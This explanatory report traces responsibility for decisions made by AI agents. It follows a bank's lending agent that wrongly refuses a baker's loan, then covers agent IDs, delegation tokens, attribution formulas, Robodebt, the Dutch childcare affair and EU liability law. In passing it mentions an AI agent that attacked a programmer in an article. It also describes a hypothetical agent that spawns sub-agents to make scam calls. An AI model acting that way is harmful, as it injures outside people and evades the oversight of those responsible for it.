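An entry that names "the lending agent" is ambiguous if hundreds of copies are running at once. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each *instance* an identifier, where an instance is roughly a single chat session or a single run of an agent. They compare the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747. The ID would also contain or link to information such as the system's documentation, previous incidents, the instance that created this one and any instances it has created.

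The links between instances make the ID useful for tracing. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates several sub-agents to make them, possibly through different companies. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and then to its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the ID may only save time. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an internet address may not reliably identify a particular agent. The scammer could also avoid IDs by choosing a company that doesn't issue them or by running the agents at home, unless the telephone service refused to connect callers without an ID.

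An ID is only as reliable as its protection against misuse. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, forge one, or attach someone else's genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues point to existing techniques against each of these attacks, including digital signatures, but warn that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation. An innocent user whose ID was stolen may lack the expertise to show what went wrong.

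An identifier establishes which agent acted, but not whether anyone allowed it to. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend the protocols behind "log in with Google" buttons to cover this. Their scheme uses three *tokens*, which are small digital documents that a computer can verify. Applied to the bank, and with a handoff to the sub-agent added, it would work as follows:

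1. The head of lending logs in with an identity provider, a service that vouches for who she is. It issues a token about her.
2. She registers the lending agent with the provider. A second token describes the agent, including its limitations.
3. She signs a *delegation token*, which refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether she has withdrawn it.
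4. The agent presents its tokens to the credit bureau, which verifies them before opening a file.
5. The lending agent passes the search to the matching agent with a narrower permission, for example to read the records of one applicant for an hour.
6. The credit bureau checks the whole sequence, from the matching agent back to the head of lending, and records it with the search.

The narrowing in step 5 prevents a sub-agent from acquiring powers that no human granted. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) makes this a formal rule. A person signs a mandate, and any mandate that an agent passes on must stay within the agent's own in the services it covers, the actions it allows and its expiry date. South and colleagues also describe a more flexible method for agents that communicate in ordinary language. The second agent restates its instructions as a precise list of permissions, and the user or the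 first agent approves and logs the list. Because a language model can misread an instruction such as "only the relevant records", South and colleagues would not rely on natural language alone to enforce limits.

It is hard to withdraw permission without cutting off too little or too much. Suppose an attacker takes control of the lending agent at noon, when the matching agent's permission still has half an hour to run. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) addresses this situation, in which a sub-agent's credential remains valid although something has gone wrong further up the chain. Conversely, if the matching agent works for twenty banks, one bank's withdrawal should not stop it working for the other nineteen. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent line of authorisation remains valid.

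Most of this is still at the proposal stage. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources in April and found no deployed standard for verifying delegation across several agents. OAuth 2.0, which South and colleagues build on, handles a single handoff well but not a series. Google's protocol for communication between agents leaves decisions about identity and permission to other protocols. The most mature standard, SPIFFE, can prove which piece of software is running but not what it is allowed to do. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a new protocol, describes the gap similarly. Payment protocols are further along. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's uses signed mandates tied to a particular transaction's contents and returns receipts, and Visa's authenticates agents to merchants.

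Ordinary practice falls short of the standards. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. With a shared key, even a good log may not show who acted. If the lending agent and three employees use the same key, the credit bureau's records cannot show which of them looked up the bakery.

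Even a perfect set of tokens would not settle who has to answer for an agent's actions. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether the person who gave permission had the legal authority to do so. They propose an official registry that ties every agent to a legal person, though the design still needs testing in practice. A more modest proposal, in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), would require every agent identity to have a designated human owner from the start who is accountable "in substance, not merely form". As with the loan officer, whether the owner is accountable in substance depends on what they have the power to do.

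### The privacy objection

Identifiers that help an investigator trace a scammer also let others track ordinary users. Chan and colleagues compare them to the cookies that track people across websites. A personal agent that runs for months could reveal a lot about its user, even if its ID contains no name, because times and activities can be enough to identify someone. Attackers could steal the database that links IDs to accounts, and governments could demand it. Under South and colleagues' scheme, the identity provider handles every login, so it could build a profile of what a person's agents do across services.

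Supporters of traceability answer that an agent can be linked to a person without everyone being able to see the link. An agent could use a different pseudonym with each service, which would make its activities across services harder to connect. It could also prove a single fact, such as that a bank has authorised it, without disclosing anything else. Chan and colleagues suggest that in some cases only government authorities should have access to a user's identity. They also oppose a universal requirement and recommend limited experiments in high-stakes settings, such as large payments and contact with strangers.

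This is a good answer for the bank's agent, since a company making decisions about other people has little claim to anonymity. It is weaker for personal agents because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, technical limits on disclosure do not bind someone who has already obtained the data. A government that can trace an agent to a person for a fraud investigation can also do so for other purposes.

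The objection also applies to the people in the records. A log detailed enough to explain why the baker was refused contains her accounts and the other firm's default. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, encryption and storing hashes in place of documents, but concede that they have not established which of these preserve enough evidence for an audit. A hash, for example, can prove that the credit file the bank produces today is the one its agent read in March, but if nobody kept the file, the hash cannot show what was in it.

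### Whose contribution mattered

Suppose the bank now has a complete log and a verified chain of permissions. It knows that the developer, the integrator, the head of lending and the loan officer were all involved, but not how much each of them mattered. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose to calculate this. They define a party's *causal contribution* to a harm as the difference between two probabilities:

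κ = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, given the same events without the party's relevant decisions)

The Greek letter κ (kappa) stands for the contribution. The example so far has treated each fault as necessary for the refusal. But a language model can produce different outputs from the same input, so it is more realistic to suppose that each fault made the refusal more likely. The table assumes that an application like the baker's, under the conditions that actually existed, would end in a wrongful refusal 80% of the time. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

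| Party | Alternative conduct | Chance of wrongful refusal | κ | Could it foresee the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model to separate similar names | 50% | 0.30 | Yes |
| Integrator | Adds the check on registration numbers | 20% | 0.60 | Yes |
| Bank | Gives officers time to check the sources | 50% | 0.30 | Yes |
| Baker | Writes her registered name | 60% | 0.20 | No |

The contributions add up to more than 0.80 because the faults interacted, so correcting any one of them would also have reduced the danger from the others.

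Causing harm is not enough for responsibility on this account. Hu and colleagues also require that a reasonably informed actor in the party's position should have foreseen it. This standard is objective, so a party cannot escape by staying ignorant. The baker had no reason to expect that her trading name would saddle her with another firm's default, and her responsibility is therefore zero. For the other parties, responsibility has to meet three conditions:

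- *Proportionality:* each party's share is proportional to its causal contribution, if the harm was foreseeable to it.
- *Completeness:* the shares add up to 1, including a residual share for institutions, such as a regulator that could have closed the gap and failed to.
- *Non-evasion:* a party with a positive contribution to a foreseeable harm always has a share above zero, however complicated the system was.

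The developer, the integrator and the bank contributed in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1. If institutions bear nothing, the shares are 25%, 50% and 25%. If a banking regulator should have required a registration check and bears 20%, the companies' shares fall to 20%, 40% and 20%. Both results satisfy all three conditions. The formulas determine the ratio between the companies but not the institutional share, because Hu and colleagues define that share as whatever remains. Somebody has to set it by judgement, and a company with good lawyers will argue that the regulator deserves most of the blame.

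κ is also hard to measure, because nobody can rerun the past without the integrator. Hu and colleagues describe it as a theoretical anchor that investigators might approximate by replaying a recorded run with one part changed. In preliminary experiments, they built monitors that read the early steps of an agent's run and estimate whether it will fail. These monitors did substantially better than chance on four sets of tasks, and one flagged badly aimed search queries about a quarter of the way through a web task. These results suggest that a bank could sometimes stop an agent in time, but they do not measure how much a particular company contributed. Hu and colleagues trace the bad queries to the developer of the search skill by interpretation.

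### When two failures were each enough

The formula also has a flaw that better data would not fix. In a different version of the story, the developer's model merged the bakery with the firm that had defaulted, and the bank independently put the bakery on an internal blacklist by mistake. Either error alone would guarantee a refusal.

The chance of refusal given what happened is 1. Without the developer's error it is still 1, because of the blacklist, so the developer's contribution is 1 − 1 = 0. Without the bank's error it is also 1, because of the merged records, so the bank's contribution is also 0. Both companies made serious mistakes, each enough to get the baker's loan refused, yet neither has any responsibility. The non-evasion condition does not help, because it only stops parties whose contribution is above zero from escaping responsibility. Completeness then assigns all responsibility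 to institutions.

Lawyers have long known about this problem, which is one reason for the test of causation described earlier. Both errors pass that test because each belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the refusal but would not have been enough without that error.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents an auditing system for such cases. Every agent, tool and human signs each message, cites the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. The messages go into a sealed record. The companies, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same code for checking the record, so none of them can rewrite it unnoticed. After an accident, the analysis proceeds in stages.

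A *production gate* first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. If the blacklist had failed to load on the day, the bank's mistake would drop out here. The system then looks for a set of causes, with no unnecessary members, whose removal would have prevented the harm. Each cause in the set receives the grade

1 ÷ (number of causes in the set + number of other facts held fixed to show their effect)

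Removing both the merged records and the blacklist entry would have prevented the refusal, with no other facts held fixed. Each error therefore gets a score of 1 ÷ (2 + 0), or one half. Finally, the system reruns the events without the proposed causes to confirm that the harm does not occur.

These grades are not shares, so they need not add up to one. In the original story, where removing any single fault would have saved the loan, every fault gets 1 ÷ (1 + 0) = 1, and so does the baker's use of her trading name. The verdict distinguishes her from the integrator by also recording whether each party had a duty and breached it, a structure Du and Chen borrow from the law of negligence. They offer the result as evidence for courts and insurers, not as a calculation of what each party owes.

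One test compared Audita with other methods on simulated accidents in a factory run by robots. Each method's error was the total distance between the grades it gave the parties and the correct ones. When either of two causes was enough to produce the accident, methods that remove one step at a time had an error of 1.0, because they gave zero to two parties who should each have received one half. Audita's error was 0. On 300 accidents with no culprit, Audita blamed nobody, while language models acting as judges named someone in every run, even when the prompt offered "none" as an answer. A more realistic test used teams of language models solving mathematics problems. Without access to the correct solutions, Audita had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language-model judge and 0.223 for the best competing method, although the latter did better than Audita on the smallest model tested.

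The benchmark's correct answers follow the same theory of graded responsibility that Audita uses, so the perfect scores show only that the program applies the theory correctly. They don't show that one half is the right degree of responsibility for the bank. The result about judges is more broadly useful because it is a reason not to rely on a chatbot to decide who caused an accident.

Audita also depends on conditions that many companies would not meet. Its confirmations are exact only if investigators can rerun the whole system exactly, which a bank renting a model from a large developer usually can't do. With such models the check becomes statistical. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version named the right agent 41% of the time, no better than language-model judges, which were right 41% to 51% of the time. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside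 the record, Audita could no longer detect part of the responsibility, though it never attributed responsibility to the wrong party as a result. Computing time doubles with each additional candidate cause and reaches about a second at eight. All the evidence comes from simulations or test problems.

Even with complete records, who is culpable depends on what each party was supposed to do. Changing the standard of duty while keeping the causal facts the same altered who was culpable in 69.8% of cases. Whether the developer was at fault for the merged names depends on the duties developers had been given, so calculating fault after the event cannot replace assigning those duties in advance.

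### When the chain becomes a network

So far the lending agent has used one sub-agent, but larger systems divide a task among many, and information reaches the result by several routes. Suppose the matching agent sends the false default to both a scoring agent and a fraud-detection agent. The scoring agent lowers the bakery's score, the fraud agent raises an alert, and the memo cites both. Two routes now connect the mistake to the memo. To handle such cases, Nian and colleagues extend attribution from recovering a chain to recovering the relevant part of a network. A log that preserved only the route through the score would look complete but omit the route through the fraud alert.

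Decisions with two sufficient causes are also likely to be more common here. If either the low score or the fraud alert would have led to a refusal, removing only one would not change the outcome. An investigator has to go back to the matching agent, where the two routes to refusal separate, to find a single change that would have made a difference.

A 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes a formal result that a single unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification of every agent downstream. If the matching agent cannot prove where its data came from, valid signatures on the score and the memo show only that two other agents passed the data along faithfully. The agents may also belong to different companies, each holding part of the record. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how such companies could produce a joint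 verdict without any one of them holding the whole record.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, examine liability under American law when one agent selects another. A person who carelessly chooses the first agent may be liable for negligent selection. Once that agent starts choosing others, Gabison and Xian expect the claim against the person to be negligent supervision instead. So if the lending agent picked the matching agent from an online marketplace, the bank could not defend itself simply by saying that no human had chosen it. A court would ask whether the bank had taken reasonable care to monitor its agent, and a bank without records would find that hard to show.

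### Requiring traceability by law

Anita Srinivasan, a law graduate writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, is less confident about existing law. She argues that it assumes one developer, one deployer and one user, while in a multi-agent system the combination of agents may be something that no human chose. Rules about defective components presuppose that a manufacturer selected the parts. An employer's liability presupposes that someone authorised the action. Courts can divide fault among several wrongdoers, but only with evidence of what each one did, and interactions between agents usually leave little. She therefore wants legislators to act before courts have to improvise, with three measures:

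- Companies would have to log every handoff between agents, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it.
- Every agent would need a verifiable identity that leads to its developer.
- The law would state how liability divides among developers whose agents combined without a human decision. It might let the victim recover everything from any of them, split liability by fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

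The case for a mandate is strongest between companies. If the bank must answer to the baker in any event, the bank, rather than the baker, needs to know which of five agents introduced the error so that it can pursue the right supplier. A mandate would also make companies keep records they would prefer not to keep because the records might be used against them. The EU's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to record events, but a duty to record handoffs in a standard form would go further.

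The proposed list of fields, however, includes the developer of each agent but not the deployer, and it has no entry for who authorised the handoff or within what limits. Nian and colleagues' result implies that an auditor could then never determine whether the matching agent had permission to search the credit database, no matter how many handoffs the companies logged. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more complete, calling for identifiers and credentials that establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. It assigns model developers to supply verifiable information about the model, agent developers to build the means of issuing credentials, and deployers to manage the credentials in use.

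Some pressure could come without legislation. A credit bureau can refuse requests from agents that present no valid delegation, much as browsers warn people away from websites without a security certificate. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that online platforms be barred from turning away a user's agent merely for being automated if it meets requirements such as auditability and revocable permission. Platforms could still exclude agents that don't meet them. The paper supports this proposal with an economic model and illustrative simulations, so how companies would respond is still unknown. Access rules also work only where an agent needs something from a service that enforces them. The bank's own scoring agent, which works on files the bank already holds, may never use such a service, so a legal duty to keep records would be harder to replace for agents like it.

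## Accessibility: whether an affected person can reach the responsible party

Suppose the law does require the bank to record every handoff. An auditor could then trace the refusal from the memo back to the matching agent, and the bank could use the same records to claim its losses from a supplier. But the baker would still have only her refusal letter. A chain of responsibility that only insiders can follow is traceable but not accessible. The person with the most reason to follow it may not know it exists or may be unable to make anyone act on it.

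### Five questions about the loan

A test of accessibility can follow the order in which an affected person meets the obstacles:

1. Can she learn that an AI system made the decision or contributed to it?
2. Can she find out who answers for it?
3. Can she get the reasons for it?
4. Can she get it changed if it is wrong?
5. Can she obtain repair for what it cost her?

| Step | What happens to the baker | Result |
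|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | The letter carries the loan officer's name and does not mention the agent | Fails |
| Who answers | The letterhead gives the bank's name and a complaints address | Passes |
| Reasons | The officer sees a score but not the default behind it | Fails unless somebody opens the log |
| Change | The bank offers to reassess her and runs the agent again on the same form | Fails unless a person compares registration numbers |
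| Repair | The bank may owe her nothing for the months without a second oven | Uncertain |

The first failure is the most damaging because it makes the others harder to notice. If the baker believes that a person read her accounts, she has little reason to ask whether a computer confused her with another firm. The reassessment is also of limited use, since the same agent will probably make the same mistake with the same trading name.

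An affected person has to know enough to ask for help, but she does not have to take every step herself. An accountant, a consumer organisation or an ombudsman could read the log for her, so the records do not have to be simple enough for every customer to understand.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed people who knew which organisation to complain to. The Department of Human Services developed it to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the financial regulator APRA's overview of the official inquiry. The scheme relied heavily on *income averaging*, which took a person's yearly earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over the year.

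Benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so averaging gave wrong answers for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. Averaging would assign her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. The department would conclude that she had hidden her earnings and demand that she repay benefits she was entitled to.

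Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to summon witnesses, delivered its findings in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted its conclusion that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

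The scheme passed the second step of the test, since the debt notices came from a known government department. It did badly on the third because a person who received a demand had to work out that the figure came from an average, then find payslips from years earlier to disprove it.

The most instructive failure was at the fourth step. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that a national tribunal struck down income averaging in many individual cases, yet the scheme continued. A person who reached the tribunal could therefore win while the department kept sending the same kind of demand to others. A correction has to change the method as well as the individual decision. Kun found this "update" missing from most accounts of accountable AI.

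The Federal Court did not rule the scheme unlawful until 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement only in 2020, The New Daily reported. The government also reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's report. Refunds could not undo all the harm; the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

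Automation made it practical to apply an unlawful rule to hundreds of thousands of people, but it was only part of the cause. Field notes in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that the use of algorithms was not new, and a clerk with a calculator could have averaged the same incomes. The calculation worked as intended, and the inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the legality of the rule behind it.

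### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. For years it treated thousands of them as fraudsters and ordered them to repay the whole allowance, sometimes over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. The demands could reach tens of thousands of euros. An early official estimate was that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the number later grew. A parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

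From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used an algorithmic risk model to select applications for closer examination. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model gave applicants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score, and that the officials who examined the selected files received no explanation of the scores. The Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the agency €2.75 million in 2021.

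Parents could see that the tax authority was demanding the money, so the affair also passed the second step. It failed the first because parents did not know about the risk model, and the third because officials gave some parents who asked for their files largely blacked-out pages. It also failed the fourth for longer than Robodebt did, because the highest Dutch administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule until 2019, while Australian claimants could win individual cases. The parliamentary committee criticised the courts as well as the tax authority, ministers and parliament.

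The model can explain some of the discrimination in who came under suspicion, but much less of the harshness that followed. Many families came under investigation because of the childcare agency they used, rather than their own scores. A parent whom an official had picked by hand would have faced the same repayment rule, so better software might have selected different victims without making their treatment fairer.

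### Accountability sinks

The two affairs show why identification alone is not enough. The responsible organisation was obvious in both, but people could not reach anyone in it who could change the outcome. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies calls such an arrangement an *accountability sink*: complainants can reach only people who have no power over the decision, and their complaints never get to those who do.

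Davies gives the example of an airline that removes a passenger from a flight. The gate attendant has no authority to make an exception to the policy, which somebody else wrote. Shouting at the attendant achieves nothing, and the manager who wrote the policy may never learn that it produced an absurd result. The sink therefore also harms the airline, by cutting off information it could use to improve the policy.

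An employee in an accountability sink receives the complaint, even if no one is blamed, whereas an employee in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a failure. The same person can be in both positions. The bank workers who had to explain automated refusals they had not made were the last people their customers could reach, whether or not anyone blamed them.

Some accountability sinks have a legitimate purpose. A loan officer who cannot override a credit policy cannot bend it for a friend, and can more easily resist pressure from an angry customer. The bank can keep these advantages if it lets the officer pass a disputed case to someone who can open the log, overrule the AI agent and have the integrator repair it. AI makes a sink easier to build, because a chatbot can receive any number of complaints and apologise for them without having the authority to resolve them.

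### A product that injures someone

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives some injured people a much clearer route to the responsible party. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, but by June only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December, a date that Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* attributes to a recent correction of the original text. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

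Suppose another bank lends the baker the money. Her new oven, which uses an AI system to control the temperature, overheats and burns her arm. The manufacturer is outside the EU and bought the control software from another company. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on the oven or in the cloud, and a company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The baker does not have to show that anyone was careless, only that a defective product injured her. She can look for a liable party as follows:

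1. The *manufacturer* of the oven is liable. So is the software company, if its component made the oven defective and the manufacturer had agreed to its use.
2. Because the manufacturer is outside the EU, the *importer* and the manufacturer's *authorised representative* are liable as well.
3. If the EU has neither an importer nor a representative, liability extends to the *fulfilment service provider*, a company that handles tasks such as storing, packing and dispatching the goods.
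4. The *distributor*, such as the shop that sold her the oven, is liable only if she cannot identify any of these parties in the EU, asks the shop to name one or to name its own supplier, and gets no name within one month.

The importer is liable alongside the manufacturer, so the baker can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide it. Only the fulfilment provider and the distributor are fallbacks. An online marketplace is treated like a distributor if it presents the oven in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the marketplace is the seller.

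The one-month rule addresses the second step of the test, because a shop that will not name its supplier may have to pay in the supplier's place. The shop can avoid this by naming another distributor, and the baker then has to ask that distributor. She does not lose her claim while she searches, because the three-year period for going to court starts only once she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable party.

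Finding a defendant helps her little if she cannot prove her case. The European Union directive requires her to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once she has sued and shown that her claim is plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court can require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an understandable form, which matters when it consists of thousands of lines of temperature logs. These rules do not cover evidence held by a company she has not sued, so if the software firm has the logs, she may need to sue it too or rely on national law.

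Sometimes the court must presume what she cannot prove:

| What the baker can establish | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | The oven was defective |
| The oven broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The oven was defective |
| The oven obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The oven was defective |
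| The oven was defective, and such defects typically cause burns | The defect caused her burn |
| Even after disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for AI. According to the directive's preamble, a claimant does not have to describe how the AI system works to convince a court that proof is too difficult, and a product's failure to keep legally required logs counts as a breach of safety rules. A court could therefore presume that a product is defective if its manufacturer neglected traceability.

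The directive partly addresses Matthias's argument about machines whose behaviour nobody can predict. Under its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable if that behaviour causes harm. But the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available would not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence.

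### Why the directive does not cover the refused loan

None of this would help the baker with her original complaint. The European Union directive provides compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. Its preamble expressly excludes privacy infringements, discrimination, and *pure economic loss*, which is financial loss that does not result from any of the harms the directive covers, such as the income the baker lost because she had no second oven.

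The lending agent might not count as defective either. The directive defines a defect as a lack of safety, which the preamble distinguishes from a lack of fitness for use. An agent that confuses two firms is a poor lending tool, but it isn't obviously unsafe the way an overheating oven is.

The directive also does not list the bank as a liable party, because it covers those who make and supply products rather than those who use them on other people. A bank that developed its own agent would count as a manufacturer, but the baker would still have no compensable damage. She could rely only on other national laws, which the directive leaves in place.

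If the overheating oven that burned her also set fire to her mixers, she could recover her medical costs and any income she lost through the injury, but not the value of the mixers, because she used them only for her business. Robodebt would also mostly fall outside the directive, because the wrongly demanded money was a financial loss. Some recipients might still have claimed for recognised psychological injury if they could show that a defective product had caused it.

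### The right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act comes closer to the loan case. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 86* entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, covering the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on a high-risk system from the Act's list of sensitive uses, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes hiring and education, but the right does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure.

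Whether the baker qualifies depends on how she runs her business. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* describes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of *natural persons* as high-risk. If she trades as an individual, the lending agent is probably high-risk. If the applicant is a company, the agent may not be, unless the bank also scores her personally, for instance because she guarantees the loan.

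The agent would stay on the list even with the officer's signature. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, so human involvement does not change the classification. But the Act itself exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks and do not materially influence the outcome. The provider, here the integrator, makes the first assessment of whether its own system qualifies. It might describe the memo as mere preparation, but that is hard to believe when the memo makes a recommendation and the officer has only a few minutes to check it.

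The right in Article 86 of the AI Act will not have practical effect until December 2027, although the article, like most of the Act, became applicable on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed to 2 December 2027 the rules that determine which listed systems are high-risk. When this postponement was still a proposal, the Commission explained in a presentation, included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that Article 86 could already apply but would have no practical effect while no system counted as high-risk.

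Many people may have to wait even longer. The amended Act generally covers a high-risk system that was on the market before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union regulation's preamble extends this rule to further copies of the same model. If an integrator sold the first copy of a lending agent in 2027 and did not change the design, a bank could apparently buy another copy in 2028 and owe no explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

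The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may already offer another route. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not otherwise provide the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, points to the GDPR's right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. That right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so the bank would cite the officer's approval. This defence may fail, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. However, like the Act's rule on credit scoring, the GDPR protects individuals and not companies.

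If the baker obtains an explanation, its value will depend on how specific it is. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A letter that gave "credit history" as the main element would not show the baker what to dispute, but one that mentioned a default two years ago would, because she would know that she had never defaulted. Article 86 does not require the bank to correct the mistake or compensate her, so it covers the third step of the test and leaves the last two to other laws.

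The Act's transparency rules, in force since August 2026, require providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. According to Kowalski, the Commission's guidelines exclude cases in which another person passes on the AI's response, as the loan officer did, so the rules do not provide the first step here.

### What accessibility costs

Publishing the names of responsible staff could expose them to harassment. Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom an AI agent attacked in an article, was an easy target partly because his name was public. The baker needs to reach someone with authority, but she does not need to know that person's name. The bank could publish an office's contact details, give her a case number and a deadline for the office's reply, and identify the person in charge only to the regulator. An anonymous office could become another accountability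 sink, so the bank should have to show that the office can reverse decisions.

Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold the agent's code than to withhold an explanation of its decision. The baker needs to learn that the agent relied on a default and that the registration number attached to it isn't hers. Neither fact reveals how the integrator's software works. If a dispute does depend on how the software works, the Product Liability Directive offers a model. It lets courts limit who sees confidential documents, restrict attendance at hearings or release redacted versions. These measures protect the company without letting it use secrecy to avoid answering.

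The number of complaints is harder to control. Suppose the bank refuses 2,000 applications a month and 5% of the applicants complain. If each complaint takes an hour, the bank needs 100 hours of staff time a month, less than one full-time job. If AI tools make complaints so easy to write that half the applicants send one, the bank needs 1,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. The bank would then be tempted to let a chatbot answer all the complaints.

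The bank would do better to sort the complaints by cause. If forty concern defaults that belong to other firms, one person can investigate how the agent matches names, then recheck every refusal that relied on a match. The bank could also ask applicants to identify the fact they dispute before a person reopens the file, as long as the refusal letter contains enough facts for them to do so. A fee would reduce the number of complaints faster, but it would shut out the people least able to absorb a mistake. Field notes that many people who received Robodebt demands were living on benefits that left them below the poverty line.

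## Liability after harm as an incentive, and where it fails

A bank that investigates why its agent confuses two firms spends its own money mostly to protect other people. The prospect of paying compensation can give it a selfish reason to investigate before anyone is harmed, but only to the extent that it expects to have to pay. The incentive is weak if the bank doubts that the baker will ever discover the mix-up or that a court would compensate her.

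### Four things that decide whether liability works

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell identified four determinants of whether liability controls a risk better than rules laid down beforehand:

- *Who knows the risk.* Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company. This is an advantage if the company understands its system better than a regulator would, and a disadvantage if it underestimates the danger.
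- *Ability to pay.* A company cannot lose more than it owns, so any harm beyond that amount has no effect on its decisions.
- *Chance of escaping suit.* Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or each may have lost too little to go to court.
- *Administrative cost.* Lawsuits are expensive, but they happen only after harm, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful companies too.

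Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the second and third of these into a formula. A company chooses the amount x that it spends on precautions so as to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as the company spends more, and q is the chance that victims sue after one. The last term is the harm, h, or the company's assets, y, whichever is smaller. Society would prefer the company to minimise x + p(x) × h, which counts all the harm. The two sums are the same only if victims always sue and the company can always pay in full. Otherwise the company spends too little on precautions even if it knows the risk exactly, and less still if it underestimates the risk.

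*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) reports estimates that the legal process consumes, on average, a dollar or more in administrative costs for every dollar a victim receives. Such costs can keep victims out of court. Suppose the agent wrongly refused 2,000 applicants and each lost $5,000. The total harm is $10 million, but if a lawsuit costs $8,000, none of them will sue alone. Shavell points out that society may lose when nobody sues, because the threat of a suit could have made the company take a cheap precaution.

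He also considers liability well suited to harms that victims observe themselves, since it uses information that the state would otherwise have to collect. A burn from an overheated oven is a harm of this kind, but a wrong refusal usually isn't, because the baker knows that the bank turned her down but not why.

### The bank's calculation

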